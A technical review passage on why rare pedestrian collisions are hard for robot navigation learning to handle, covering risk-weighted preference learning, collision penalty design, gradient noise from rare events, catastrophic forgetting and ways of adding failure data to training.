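Including the risk in the question avoids some of these difficulties. As an invented example, suppose raters choose between a robot that always arrives late, which loses it 1 point, and a robot that arrives on time but has a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone. If the penalty for a collision is 10 points, the punctual robot loses 0.1 points on average, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 29 per cent of raters will choose the late one. If the penalty is 100 points, both robots lose 1 point on average and the raters split evenly. At 300 points, 88 per cent choose the late robot.

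A few dozen answers could distinguish between these penalties, whereas a direct comparison between a collision and a safe pass would produce almost unanimous answers in all three cases. Multiplying the penalty by a small probability brings the gap back to where the sigmoid is steep. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, nearly everybody chooses the late robot, but the experimenter can lower the stated risk to 0.1 per cent and ask again. The person is trading time for safety, as a careful driver does at a doorway, but here the experimenter knows what odds the person had in mind.

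Skalse and colleagues show that choices between such gambles determine the relative sizes of rewards and penalties, even when people make no mistakes. But their proof assumes that people weigh each outcome by its actual probability. If people treat a 1 per cent risk as if it were 8 per cent, they will choose each option equally often when the penalty for a collision is only about 13 points, but an algorithm that assumes they go by expected value will infer a penalty of 100 points.

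### Cumulative prospect theory

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possible error. It replaces expected value with cumulative prospect theory, a description of how people choose between gambles that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The theory changes both the values of outcomes and their probabilities.

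In this model, people judge values as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as what they expected. A gain of x counts as x^α and a loss of x counts as −λ × x^η. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, α and η are 0.88 and λ is 2.25, so a gain of 10 points counts as 7.6 and a loss of 10 points as about −17. People therefore dislike losses more than they like equal gains. They also become less sensitive as amounts grow, so a loss of 100 points feels only 7.6 times as bad as a loss of 10.

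For probabilities, Tung and colleagues use the formula

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

If γ is 1, w(p) equals p. If γ is 0.61, a probability of 1 per cent gets a weight of about 8 per cent, and one of 90 per cent gets only 78 per cent. The theory applies the formula to cumulative probabilities, starting from the worst loss. If the worst of 50 equally likely outcomes is a loss, it gets w(2%), or about 10 per cent. The next worst gets w(4%) − w(2%), or about 3 per cent. Most of the extra weight therefore goes to the worst outcome, which for a pavement robot would often be a collision.

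The experiment took place in simulated corridors, junctions, doorways and open spaces, with pedestrians who steered towards their goals and away from one another. The robot could go forward, slow down, stop, turn left or right, or go forward to the left or right. Tung and colleagues simulated each of these seven actions 50 times in every scene. They summarised each run by five features: the robot's smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far it made pedestrians deviate, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions.

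Three computer programs served as teachers in place of human raters. They all valued the five features in the same way but compared actions differently. One used expected value, and the other two followed cumulative prospect theory, one with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and one with more extreme ones. Of the two learning algorithms, one assumed expected value, while the other assumed cumulative prospect theory and estimated both the reward function and the distortions. Tung and colleagues then measured regret in new scenes, which here means the difference in value between the action the teacher would choose and the action the learner chose. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

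Each learner did best with the teacher that matched its assumptions. When the teacher used expected value, the expected-value learner had lower regret because the prospect-theory learner had extra parameters to estimate. With both prospect-theory teachers, the prospect-theory learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons. The expected-value learner's regret stayed higher, and more comparisons of the same kind did not correct its wrong assumption.

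These results show that a wrong model of how people weigh risks can distort a reward function. They don't show that real raters follow cumulative prospect theory, because no people took part, and Tung and colleagues call the results preliminary. The comparison also somewhat favours cumulative prospect theory, which includes expected value as a special case. With enough data, its learner can in principle imitate either kind of teacher, while the expected-value learner can imitate only an expected-value teacher.

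The experiment also provides little evidence about truly rare collisions. If an action causes a collision once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one in 50 runs is only about 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent of samples contain no collision, so the teacher ignores the risk whatever weighting formula it uses. When a single collision does appear, it makes up 2 per cent of the sample, which is 20 times its true frequency. The prospect-theory teacher may then raise its weight to 10 per cent, or 100 times the true frequency.

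The collisions weren't especially serious either. Each one took 0.25 points from the teachers' score, while a unit of progress added 0.30. How the two numbers compare depends on the units of the features, but the experiment had nothing like a collision penalty hundreds of times larger than the penalty for a delay, which is the case where the sigmoid causes the most trouble.

### Do people overweight rare harms?

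*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) provides some human evidence for cumulative prospect theory in a setting closer to robotics. In an online study, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. If they accelerated, they would get a $500 ticket if the light turned red, and if they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop even when the chance of a red light was only 5 per cent and accelerating was better on average. Cumulative prospect theory predicted the answers better than a model in which people maximise expected value with occasional mistakes.

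However, the size of the distortion depends heavily on the formula. Kwon and colleagues use the weighting function that Tversky and Kahneman originally proposed, which for losses is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.69 for δ, a 1 per cent risk gets a weight of 4 per cent in their formula, half its weight in the newer formula that Tung and colleagues use. The ratio between the two weights grows as events become rarer. A collision with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets a weight of about 0.17 per cent in Tversky and Kahneman's formula and 2.1 per cent, about twelve times as much, in the newer one with γ at 0.61. If a robot inferred the penalty for a collision from people's choices, this difference would carry over into its estimate.

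People may not overweight rare harms if nobody tells them the odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to sample outcomes before choosing for real money.

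One of the problems resembles the choice between a late robot and a risky one. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss, as if they gave the rare large loss too much weight, but only 28 per cent of those who learned by sampling did.

Small samples explain much of this. Across all the problems, the median student drew only 15 outcomes in total from the two buttons, and 78 per cent of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its probability. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who saw it less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent outcomes also influenced students more than earlier ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few outcomes a person has seen.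 The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

Later experiments found the same pattern. A review, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021), reports an average gap of 13.3 percentage points between the two ways of learning for events with a probability of 5 per cent or less. Psychologists disagree about the cause. One objection is that people see too few rare events, so their choices may be reasonable given what they saw. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes this objection but argues that such sampling error is not the whole explanation. With either cause, a robot that learns from people's choices would treat a collision as less serious than people would if they knew the true odds.

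### Which case does a person watching clips resemble?

A person who compares two finished clips, as in FAPL, sees only one outcome in each, so there is no probability to overweight or underweight unless the person thinks about what else could have happened. Probability weighting matters when the question includes a range of outcomes, as Tung and colleagues propose, and its effect then depends on how the experimenter presents them. If the rater reads that 2 per cent of trips end in a collision, the rater is deciding from description and may well overweight the risk. If the rater watches 50 clips of each action one after another, the task is more like the students' button pressing.

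Unlike the students, who earned or lost their own money, a rater loses nothing when a simulated robot hits a simulated pedestrian. Hertwig and Wulff consider it an open question how far watching other people's experiences works like having one's own. A filmed collision might also be more memorable than a number on a screen, especially if it comes near the end of the clips. Researchers would have to test these differences with actual raters. But if a collision happens once in 1,000 trips, about 95 per cent of people who watch 50 clips of an action will never see one, and they will probably judge the action as if it were safe.

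Assuming the wrong kind of distortion could be worse than assuming none. Suppose raters who have watched many clips treat a 1 per cent risk as if it were 0.5 per cent, and they split evenly between the punctual robot and the late one. For them, a collision must be as bad as losing 200 points. An expected-value learner would infer 100 points, half the correct figure. A learner that assumes the 8 per cent weight would infer about 13, and its robot would take far too many risks.

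Tung and colleagues let their learner estimate the weighting, which is safer, but the learner would need choices at several probabilities to separate the weighting from the penalty. It also can't take a value of γ from the research on experience. *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the early studies defined the gap by what people chose and did not measure their weighting functions. Even a correct estimate would not settle whether a robot should act on people's exaggerated fear of rare harms or correct for it.

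It therefore seems better to tell raters the odds of a collision, so that they at least know one can happen. Experimenters should vary the probabilities and present them in more than one way, because an answer that changes with the presentation is a poor guide to how bad people think the collision is.

### Labels without people

*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) generates preference labels automatically, instead of asking people, for pairs of short segments of simulated driving. A segment without a collision is always preferred to one with a collision. If both are safe, or if both contain a collision, the segment in which the robot gets closer to its goal is preferred. Unsafe proximity to pedestrians affects only the strength of the label.

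The labels are numbers rather than choices. A safe segment gets 0.9 and one with a collision gets 0.1, as if 90 per cent of people preferred the safe one. A segment with more progress gets 0.7 and the other gets 0.3. Proximity to people can change these values by at most 0.1 in either direction, so the segment with more progress is still preferred, however long the robot spends too close to people. A neural network then learns a reward function from 2,000 such labels with the Bradley-Terry model.

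Chen and colleagues used this reward function with IQL, CQL and TD3BC, three algorithms that train a policy entirely from stored data. They compared it with a hand-written reward function and one learned from human labels. The table gives the share of 500 simulated test trips that ended in a collision.

| Training algorithm | Hand-written reward | Human labels | SPLC's automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
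| IQL | 6.2% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| CQL | 63.6% | 17.4% | 4.6% |
| TD3BC | 13.0% | 7.0% | 7.4% |

The improvement with CQL is large. With IQL, automatic labels led to 27 collisions and human labels to 34, a difference that could easily be chance. With TD3BC, human labels led to slightly fewer collisions, but the robot ran out of time on 30.8 per cent of trips, against 2.0 per cent with SPLC. So automatic labels can work at least as well as human ones in this simulation. Chen and colleagues also ran the IQL version on a real TurtleBot4, a small wheeled robot, which passed five pedestrians and reached its goal without touching anyone.

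None of this tests rare collisions, because 23.6 per cent of trips in the stored data ended in a collision, which gave the algorithm plenty of examples. Even the best policy hit someone on about one trip in 22.

SPLC's designers also set how bad a collision is when they choose the labels, rather than learning it from the comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.9 corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2 points and a label of 0.7 to a gap of 0.85. The fixed labels keep the gap from growing without limit, but they also make a collision only about 2.6 times as important as a difference in progress. The rule that a safe segment always wins applies only to single pairs. If the network reproduced the labels exactly, better progress in three segments could outweigh a collision in a fourth when rewards are added up over a whole trip. In practice, the network is fitted to 2,000 labels at once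 and can't match them all exactly, so the learned penalty may be larger or smaller.

The designers still choose the order of the criteria, the size of the danger zone and the numbers in the labels, although Chen and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid designing a detailed reward function by hand. Changing the label from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the gap for a collision from 2.2 to 4.6 points, and the designers have no judgements from raters or pedestrians to show which number is right.

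## Why does averaging over experience undervalue a rare collision?

With the right penalty and unlimited data, an expected value counts a rare collision at exactly its probability times that penalty, so averaging does not by itself undervalue it. In the delivery example, collisions carried a penalty of 100 points and happened on one trip in 10,000, which lowered the average by 0.01 points. Collisions with a penalty of 10,000 points that happen on one trip in a million would lower it by the same amount, even though they are 100 times rarer.

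In practice, engineers often choose the collision penalty without measuring harm, and training has to estimate the average from a limited number of trips. A neural network can also forget what it learned from an early collision once the robot stops having collisions.

### How many collisions cancel one arrival?

SPLC's designers decide indirectly, through their labels, how much a collision counts, whereas engineers who write a reward function decide this directly. In *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*, Park, Racca and colleagues (2026) train a simulated indoor robot with what they call the standard reward for navigation. The robot gains 2.5 points for a successful trip, plus points for progress towards the goal, and loses 0.1 for a collision and 0.01 for every time step. Twenty-five collisions therefore cancel the 2.5 points for a successful trip, and one collision lowers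 the score as much as a delay of ten steps. The robot would score higher by brushing against somebody than by waiting eleven steps to avoid it.

This reading depends on two details. The formula gives the reward for a single step, so the robot probably loses 0.1 for every step in which it touches someone, and 25 steps of contact would cancel the whole bonus. The bonus may also require a trip without collisions. Park and colleagues define success that way in one of the rules they use to score trips after training. If the same definition applies during training, the robot loses 2.6 points at the first contact rather than 0.1. One reason to keep the penalty moderate is that the simulated people don't react to the robot and may walk into it, so a heavy penalty would punish it for some collisions it could hardly prevent.

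Other reward functions penalise collisions very differently. *DenseCAvoid* (2020), which trains a robot for dense crowds, gives 20 points for arriving and deducts 20 for a collision, so one collision cancels one arrival. *IndoorSim-to-OutdoorReal* (2023) gives 10 points for arriving and deducts 0.003 for a collision, so it takes more than 3,300 collisions to cancel one arrival. The researchers kept this penalty small because reversing often caused the robot's collisions, and they deducted up to 0.3 for reversing instead. The reversing penalty might have helped in the Arizona accident, in which the robot reversed into a pedestrian, but it doesn't apply when a robot hits someone while driving forwards.

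The ratio can also be misleading. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) gives 2,000 points for arriving and deducts 200 for a collision, but ten collisions don't cancel one arrival, because a collision also ends the trip. A robot that was certain to arrive loses 2,200 points by hitting someone, while a robot that had no chance of arriving loses only 200. The loss depends on the robot's chance of arriving, not on the harm to the pedestrian.

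Ending the trip after a collision can also make learning harder. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that loses 0.2 points for each step it spends inside an obstacle but is allowed to continue. In early trials, collisions ended the attempt, and the version of the policy without an extra safety reward ended up colliding every time. Like the small penalty in *IndoorSim-to-OutdoorReal*, this design was chosen to make training work. Such choices may be sensible, but they don't estimate how bad it is to hit a person.

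### Most batches contain no collision

Even if the engineers have found the right penalty, the robot still has to learn how often each way of driving leads to a collision. In a typical form of reinforcement learning, the policy completes a batch of simulated trips, or episodes, and training then adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that seems likely to raise the average reward. This direction, called the gradient, is only an estimate because it comes from a sample of trips.

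If the policy hits someone on one trip in 10,000, the chance that a batch of 256 trips contains no collision is

0.9999^256 ≈ 0.975.

So in about 39 of every 40 batches, the policy hits no one and the estimated collision rate is zero. The remaining batch usually contains one collision, which gives an estimate of 1 in 256, or 39 times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but no single batch can give an estimate close to the true rate.

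In the delivery example, the careful policy loses 0.02 points per trip by arriving late, but with a collision penalty of 1,000 points it is still better on average than the fast policy. Yet if training compared the two on 256 trips each, the fast policy would win by 0.02 points per trip in about 39 comparisons out of 40. In the other comparison, a collision would lower its average to about −2.9, and it would lose by almost 3.9. That loss outweighs the 39 small wins, so the average over all 40 comparisons correctly favors the careful policy.

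However, many training programs limit the size of each update to keep learning stable. If the limit made the bad batch's update only ten times as large as an ordinary one, the 39 small updates towards speed would outweigh it. The average itself would then be wrong, and running more batches would not correct it.

How many trips would give a good estimate of the collision rate? Let p be the true rate and n the number of trips. The relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error divided by the true value, is

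√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np).

Since np is the expected number of collisions, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many collisions the robot has had, rather than how many trips went well. Reducing the relative error to 10 per cent takes about 100 collisions, or a million trips at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The estimate would still fall within 10 per cent of the true rate only about two times in three. Getting that close 95 per cent of the time would take about 3.8 million trips.

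If each trip lasts a minute, a million trips amount to almost two years of continuous driving. Simulators can produce that many because they run many robots at once and faster than real time. But the policy changes after every batch, so the old batches come from policies the robot no longer uses. The number of trips needed also grows as the robot improves. At one collision in 100,000 trips, the same 10 per cent precision takes ten million trips.

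### What a larger penalty changes

Increasing the penalty seems an obvious answer, and if the penalty was too low, it does correct the exchange rate. It doesn't make the estimate more precise. Let C be the penalty and k the number of collisions in n trips. The estimated loss from collisions is C × k / n, which has

- a true average of C × p
- a standard deviation of C × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Dividing the second by the first gives the same relative error as before, because C cancels. With a rate of 1 in 10,000 and a batch of 256, the standard deviation is about 6.25 times the average, whatever the penalty:

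| Penalty | True average loss per trip | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.625 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 6.25 |

A larger collision penalty can make the other parts of the reward harder to learn from, because they stay the same size. At a penalty of 100, the noise from collisions is about three times as large as the 0.02 points that the careful policy loses by arriving late, and at 10,000 it is more than 300 times as large. The robot may then have trouble learning to drive efficiently, even if it doesn't become too cautious.

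Some algorithms can't use a large penalty. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing programs to avoid outcomes the researchers declared catastrophic. For Space Invaders, they used an algorithm that converts every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than the reward for one good shot.

Engineers can give the robot more frequent information by penalizing closeness as well as contact. *From Seeing to Experiencing* deducts up to 0.02 points at every step, with larger deductions the closer the robot is to an obstacle. This penalty gives the robot something to learn from on almost every trip, but engineers must also choose how much closeness counts relative to a collision. In this case, 10,000 steps at the closest distance would add up to the 200-point deduction for one collision.

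### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022) give a more general account of why rare events are hard to learn from in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that most ordinary driving data contains very little information about safety but still adds noise to the gradient. They published a revised version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, in *Nature Communications* in 2024.

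Let X be the amount by which one piece of data would change one of the network's parameters. Standard training averages this over all n pieces of data:

μ₁ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n.

Liu and Feng divide the data into ordinary events and rare, critical ones. They assume that ordinary events, such as stretches of empty road, push the parameter up or down by amounts that average out to zero. The alternative estimate, μ₂, keeps the rare contributions and replaces the ordinary ones with zero. It still divides by n, so it has the same average, μ, as the original estimate.

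They then compare the variance, which measures how much an estimate fluctuates from batch to batch. Leaving out the ordinary data never increases it. To say how much it falls, Liu and Feng add an independence assumption: the average of X² is the same for rare events as for all the data together. If ρ is the share of data that comes from rare events, the variances for a single piece of data satisfy

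variance of the rare-only estimate = ρ × E[X²] − μ² ≤ ρ × (E[X²] − μ²) = ρ × variance of the full estimate,

where E[X²] is the average of X². The variance of the full estimate is therefore at least 1/ρ times as large. If one piece of data in 10,000 comes from a rare event, the factor is 10,000, and the typical error of the full estimate is at least 100 times that of the rare-only one.

The reduction in variance depends mostly on the independence assumption. Liu and Feng defend it for the start of training, when the network's parameters are random and an approaching child may produce no larger adjustments than an empty pavement. It is much less plausible once a large penalty multiplies the contribution of every collision. Suppose ordinary data contribute +1 or −1 at random and a collision, which makes up one piece of data in 10,000, contributes −100. The average of X² is then about 2, of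 which ordinary data and collisions supply about 1 each. Leaving out the ordinary data therefore only halves the variance, whereas under the independence assumption it would divide the variance by 10,000.

Liu and Feng claim that the variance could grow "exponentially" with rarity, but they define rarity as the number of factors of ten in 1/ρ, so an event with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a rarity of 4 and one of 1 in 100,000 has a rarity of 5. The exponential growth is the factor 1/ρ expressed on this scale. The theorem compares two estimates but doesn't show that the variance of standard training rises as events get rarer. The journal version argues that rarity hardly affects the variance of the rare-only estimate, which would imply such a rise. But that estimate still divides by all n pieces of data, and more of them count as zero when critical events are rarer, so its variance normally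 falls.

The noise does grow relative to the signal, as explained in the 2022 version. If individual contributions stay the same size while critical events become ten times rarer, the signal shrinks tenfold but the noise from ordinary data does not. Standard training then needs 100 times as much data for the same relative precision, while the rare-only estimate needs ten times as much. But the rare-only estimate still depends on critical events being in the data, so it would be zero in the 39 batches out of 40 that have none.

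### Why near misses belong with crashes

The estimate from rare events alone also fails if engineers keep the wrong events. Liu and Feng warn that learning from crashes alone may not be enough, because an algorithm also has to learn from successful escapes.

Suppose people step out of a doorway in front of the delivery robot ten times. The robot brakes each time, but once it brakes too late and hits someone. Training on only the crash may make the robot less likely to brake, because braking was followed by a large penalty. The nine near misses show that braking earlier usually works. Discarding them with the ordinary data would break the assumption that the discarded contributions average out to zero.

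Parts of a crash recording may be ordinary, too. The robot could have driven without fault for a minute before the door opened, and Liu and Feng think such stretches should not count as critical. Deciding where the danger starts is hard, and they describe the definition of rare events as an open problem.

Liu's team avoided some of this difficulty in its own 2023 application, which trained virtual cars to create dangerous situations for a real self-driving car on a test track. Mcity, the Michigan research centre that Liu directs, explains that this training removed information that was not critical to safety. According to the University of Michigan (2023), the method can make testing thousands of times faster. But the virtual cars only had to learn how to create danger, so they could learn little from ordinary traffic. A delivery robot also has to reach its destination, and it learns how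 to do that mainly from ordinary trips. If training discarded those trips altogether, the robot might learn to avoid collisions by staying at its charging station.

### From cars to pavement robots

The batch calculations apply to any machine because they depend on how often an event occurs, not on the vehicle's speed or size. In current work on cars, *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the scarcity of dangerous encounters as a reason why it is hard to produce safe driving by trial and error.

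Accident rates for cars do not carry over to pavement robots. Liu and Feng use a figure of roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles for human drivers. Pavement robots probably touch people more often than that, though public records are too poor to determine how often. A slow robot also has more chances to prevent a collision. At 1.6 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops within 65 centimetres, and the pedestrian can often step aside.

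Even so, dangerous moments could make up a tiny share of the robot's experience. A robot that makes ten decisions a second on one-minute trips makes six million decisions in 10,000 trips. If one trip ends in a collision after a second of danger, only ten of those decisions fall within that second, or one in 600,000. Liu and Feng report that the usual methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while ratios in self-driving can exceed a million to one. Near misses would make the robot's ratio less extreme, but nobody knows by how much.

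Low speed also makes the harm from collisions more varied. Most contacts might be harmless, but a fall could break an older person's hip. If one collision in 100 causes a serious injury (another invented number), then a robot with one collision in 10,000 trips seriously injures someone once in a million trips. Estimating that rate to within about 10 per cent would take 100 million trips, roughly nine times the number of deliveries Starship has reported. A robot could therefore estimate the average harm from minor bumps fairly accurately and still have almost no data on the collisions that cause serious injuries.

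### Dilution and forgetting

Park and colleagues suggest another problem, which is that a network compresses all its experience into the same parameters, so everything else easily dilutes the signals from a few critical failures. One collision in a batch of 256 trips gets a weight of only 1/256, as it should in an average, and the size of the penalty should make up for the small weight. Dilution is therefore an additional problem only if the network fails to represent the danger even though the average is right.

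Park and colleagues do not measure dilution directly. Adding an external memory for surprising moments raised the number of successful trips, but it did not reduce collisions with people in crowds like those in training. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence that dilution caused those collisions.

There is better evidence that networks forget. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) studied deep Q-networks, which predict the total future reward of each action and usually choose the action with the highest prediction. They train on a store of recent experiences. Once a network has learned to avoid a catastrophe, the old examples leave the store and no new ones replace them. Training on other situations still adjusts the network's parameters, which can also change its prediction for the dangerous action. Eventually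 that prediction becomes high again, and the program has to repeat the catastrophe to relearn that the action is bad.

One test was a simple game in which a player moves left or right on a hill. Standing higher earns more points, but a player who goes too far falls off. The best strategy is to turn back above a certain height. The network at first learned to avoid the edge, but later it always moved right. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the network settled into a constant failure rate, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

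Lipton and colleagues argue that a large penalty doesn't help, because it is lost when the catastrophe is dropped from the stored experience. Training more often on the catastrophes didn't help either, which suggests that missing examples were not the whole problem. They had more success when they added a second network that kept a permanent record of the moments before each catastrophe and flagged similar situations to the first network. On the hill, every program with this addition stopped falling within 14 runs. So it may have been important to learn about the approach to the danger as well as to remember the fall.

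Saunders and colleagues tested forgetting more directly with the video game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the player's paddle going near the bottom of the screen, and set a penalty larger than the best total score for a whole game. No points gained later could make up for a catastrophe, yet the program never stopped causing them.

To find out why, they counted how often a trained program attempted the forbidden move with a separate component blocking that move. The program normally picks moves at random according to the network's probabilities, so they also tested a version that always picks the most probable move.

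| How the program picks moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using the network's probabilities | 0.012 attempts per game | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

The program's attempts at the forbidden move fell only when learning stopped. Removing random choices did not reduce them, which suggests that those choices were not the main cause. While the program was still learning, the probability it gave to the forbidden move varied from one in a billion to 0.3, even though it had already mastered the game. This is good evidence that this program was forgetting.

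The Pong result is much weaker evidence about robots, because Pong has one paddle and a few possible moves, whereas a street has people who behave differently every time. The algorithms are also about ten years old. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports temporary gains in reward alongside repeated safety violations in a driving task where the car can't see a pedestrian at first. Forgetting could explain this, but so could a penalty that is too low or a noisy gradient.

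Still, the conditions for forgetting exist in robot navigation. As a simulated robot improves, it crashes less often, so it has fewer collisions to learn from. Park and colleagues train their robot with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from each new batch of experience and then discards it. If one trip in 10,000 ended in a collision and each batch held 256 trips, about 39 batches would pass between collisions on average.

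A company can stop the forgetting by switching off learning before it puts the robot on the street, but it must then choose which version of the policy to keep. Average reward would be a poor guide, since a version that has forgotten the danger may score just as well on a few hundred ordinary trips. Researchers could check for forgetting by saving several versions from late in training and running each through the same dangerous encounters. If the collision rates differed far more than chance would explain while the average rewards were about the same, forgetting would be a likely explanation.

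## Can the missing collisions be added to the training data?

Engineers can keep a robot from forgetting collisions only if its training data contains some. The easiest source is the failed trips that a simulated robot produces while it learns. Researchers can also record failures on purpose, invent them, or fill a simulation with pedestrians who cause them. But the less the added collisions resemble real ones on a pavement, the harder it is to decide how often they should occur in training and how much weight to give them.

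### Learning from failed trips

Behaviour cloning can't make good use of a recorded collision. If the robot in the recording drove into a table leg, the cloned policy would learn to drive into table legs. The recording shows that something went wrong, but not what the robot should have done instead.

In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use failed trips to judge actions and only successful trips as examples to copy. They collected data by having an existing policy drive a small simulated robot through a cluttered room of 10 by 10 metres. Of the 200,000 samples, 90 per cent come from successful trips and 10 per cent from trips that ended in a collision.

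Their training algorithm is IQL, which Chen and colleagues also used with their automatic labels. Its critic estimates how much reward the robot can expect after each action. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each one by e^A, where A is the critic's estimate of how much better the action was than what the robot could normally expect in that situation. The weight is 2.7 when A is +1 and 0.37 when A is −1.

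These weights are always positive, so the policy can copy a bad action less but can't learn to do the opposite. This may be why simply mixing failed trips with successful ones made the robot worse. Wang and colleagues instead train the critic on both kinds of trip and the policy only on successful ones. Suppose the robot passed a table leg with three centimetres to spare on one successful trip and half a metre on another. Plain cloning copies both routes equally. In Wang and colleagues' method, collisions with table legs lower the critic's estimate for passing so close, so the policy mostly copies the wider route.

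Wang and colleagues tested the policies in the original room and two new ones. The table shows the percentage of trips that ended in a collision, with the reported spread for the overall figures.

| Method | Data | All rooms | Hardest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Successes only | 13.1 ± 3.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary IQL | Successes only | 12.3 ± 2.7 | 27.4 |
| Ordinary IQL | Successes and failures mixed | 14.8 ± 3.0 | 32.4 |
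| Separated method | Failures train only the critic | 10.9 ± 1.6 | 25.3 |

The separated method had the lowest collision rate in every room and completed the most trips, but the overall ranges overlap. Its rate corresponds to 49 collisions in 450 trips (50 routes in each of three rooms, repeated three times), compared with 59 for behaviour cloning. The hardest room accounts for eight of the ten-collision difference. The improvement over IQL trained only on successes, which is the comparison that best isolates the value of the failed trips, was just 1.4 percentage points.

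Failed trips made up 10 per cent of the data, but the separated method drew only 1.5 per cent of the critic's training samples from them, or about four in a batch of 256. Wang and colleagues kept this share low so that the robot would not become too cautious. Some of the improvement over naive mixing may therefore come from using fewer failures, rather than from keeping them out of the policy's training data.

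The simulated rooms also contained furniture-like obstacles rather than a crowd. In a real-world test, a four-legged robot avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly, which is encouraging but is only one encounter. Because the policy copies only successful trips, it has no examples of what to do in situations that only the failed trips reached. The cloned robot that drifted towards the shopfront had the same problem.

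### Negative demonstrations

Researchers can drive a robot badly themselves instead of waiting for it to fail. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Social Navigation from Positive and Negative Demonstrations and Rule-Based Specifications*, steered a simulated robot with a keyboard to record good and bad ways of boarding a lift with people. They collected about 732 positive and 170 negative demonstrations for one layout, and 662 and 194 for its mirror image.

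Their method learns a reward function from these recordings. A positive demonstration raises the reward for similar movements in similar situations, and a negative one lowers it. To do this, the algorithm labels good behaviour γ = +1 and bad behaviour γ = −1, and multiplies the similarity between two examples by

cos(π/2 × (γ − γ′)).

The result is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. Ten times a second, the robot simulates 120 combinations of speed and turning over the next three seconds. It chooses the one with the best total of learned reward, progress towards the goal and distance from obstacles.

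Kim and colleagues tested the effect of negative examples in a space where a person stood in the middle with a corridor on either side. With only positive demonstrations, the algorithm gave high rewards to both corridors, especially the right-hand one, which had more recordings. When the researchers added 337 negative samples from collisions with the person, the reward near the person fell and the robot's preferred path moved further to the right.

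In the lift simulations, two people boarded while a third got out. The robot succeeded in 99.4 per cent of 500 trials in one layout (three failures) and 99.6 per cent in the other (two failures). Two earlier methods succeeded in between 65 and 79 per cent. Without the learned reward, the robot's success rate fell to 83.0 and 79.8 per cent, so the demonstrations helped. But Kim and colleagues did not test the lift robot with only the negative demonstrations removed, so we can't tell from these results whether they mattered or whether about 700 good demonstrations would have been enough.

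The labels don't show how bad a collision is, either. The formula allows values of γ between −1 and +1, but Kim and colleagues used only the two extremes. So a movement that brushes somebody's coat gets the same −1 as one that knocks them over, and positive demonstrations of similar movements can offset either one.

### Invented collisions

An older method needs no recorded failures, because two bodies can't occupy the same place. *Social NCE* (Liu, Yan and Alahi, 2020) starts with ordinary recordings and takes each pedestrian's position at each of the next few time steps. It places eight points in a circle around each position, 60 centimetres away in the robot experiments, and shifts each point slightly at random. These points become examples of places the robot should not be. With five pedestrians, this gives 40 examples for each future time step.

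The network converts the robot's recent observations into a short list of numbers, and does the same for each possible future position. An extra training objective makes the observations more similar to the position the robot really reached than to the dangerous ones. If s₀ is the similarity to the real position and s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities to the dangerous positions, the network tries to reduce

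−log(e^(s₀/τ) / (e^(s₀/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …)).

The setting τ controls how much small differences matter. To score well, the network has to represent where people are about to be. Training it only to copy a driver in ordinary situations often didn't require this.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 5,000 simulated demonstrations in which a trained navigation policy moved among five pedestrians. Behaviour cloning alone led to a collision on 11.1 per cent of test trips. Adding the invented positions reduced this to 3.4 per cent without making the trips noticeably slower, but scattering them at random instead raised it to 18.6 per cent. A random position may be safe, so treating it as a mistake can teach the robot to avoid safe routes.

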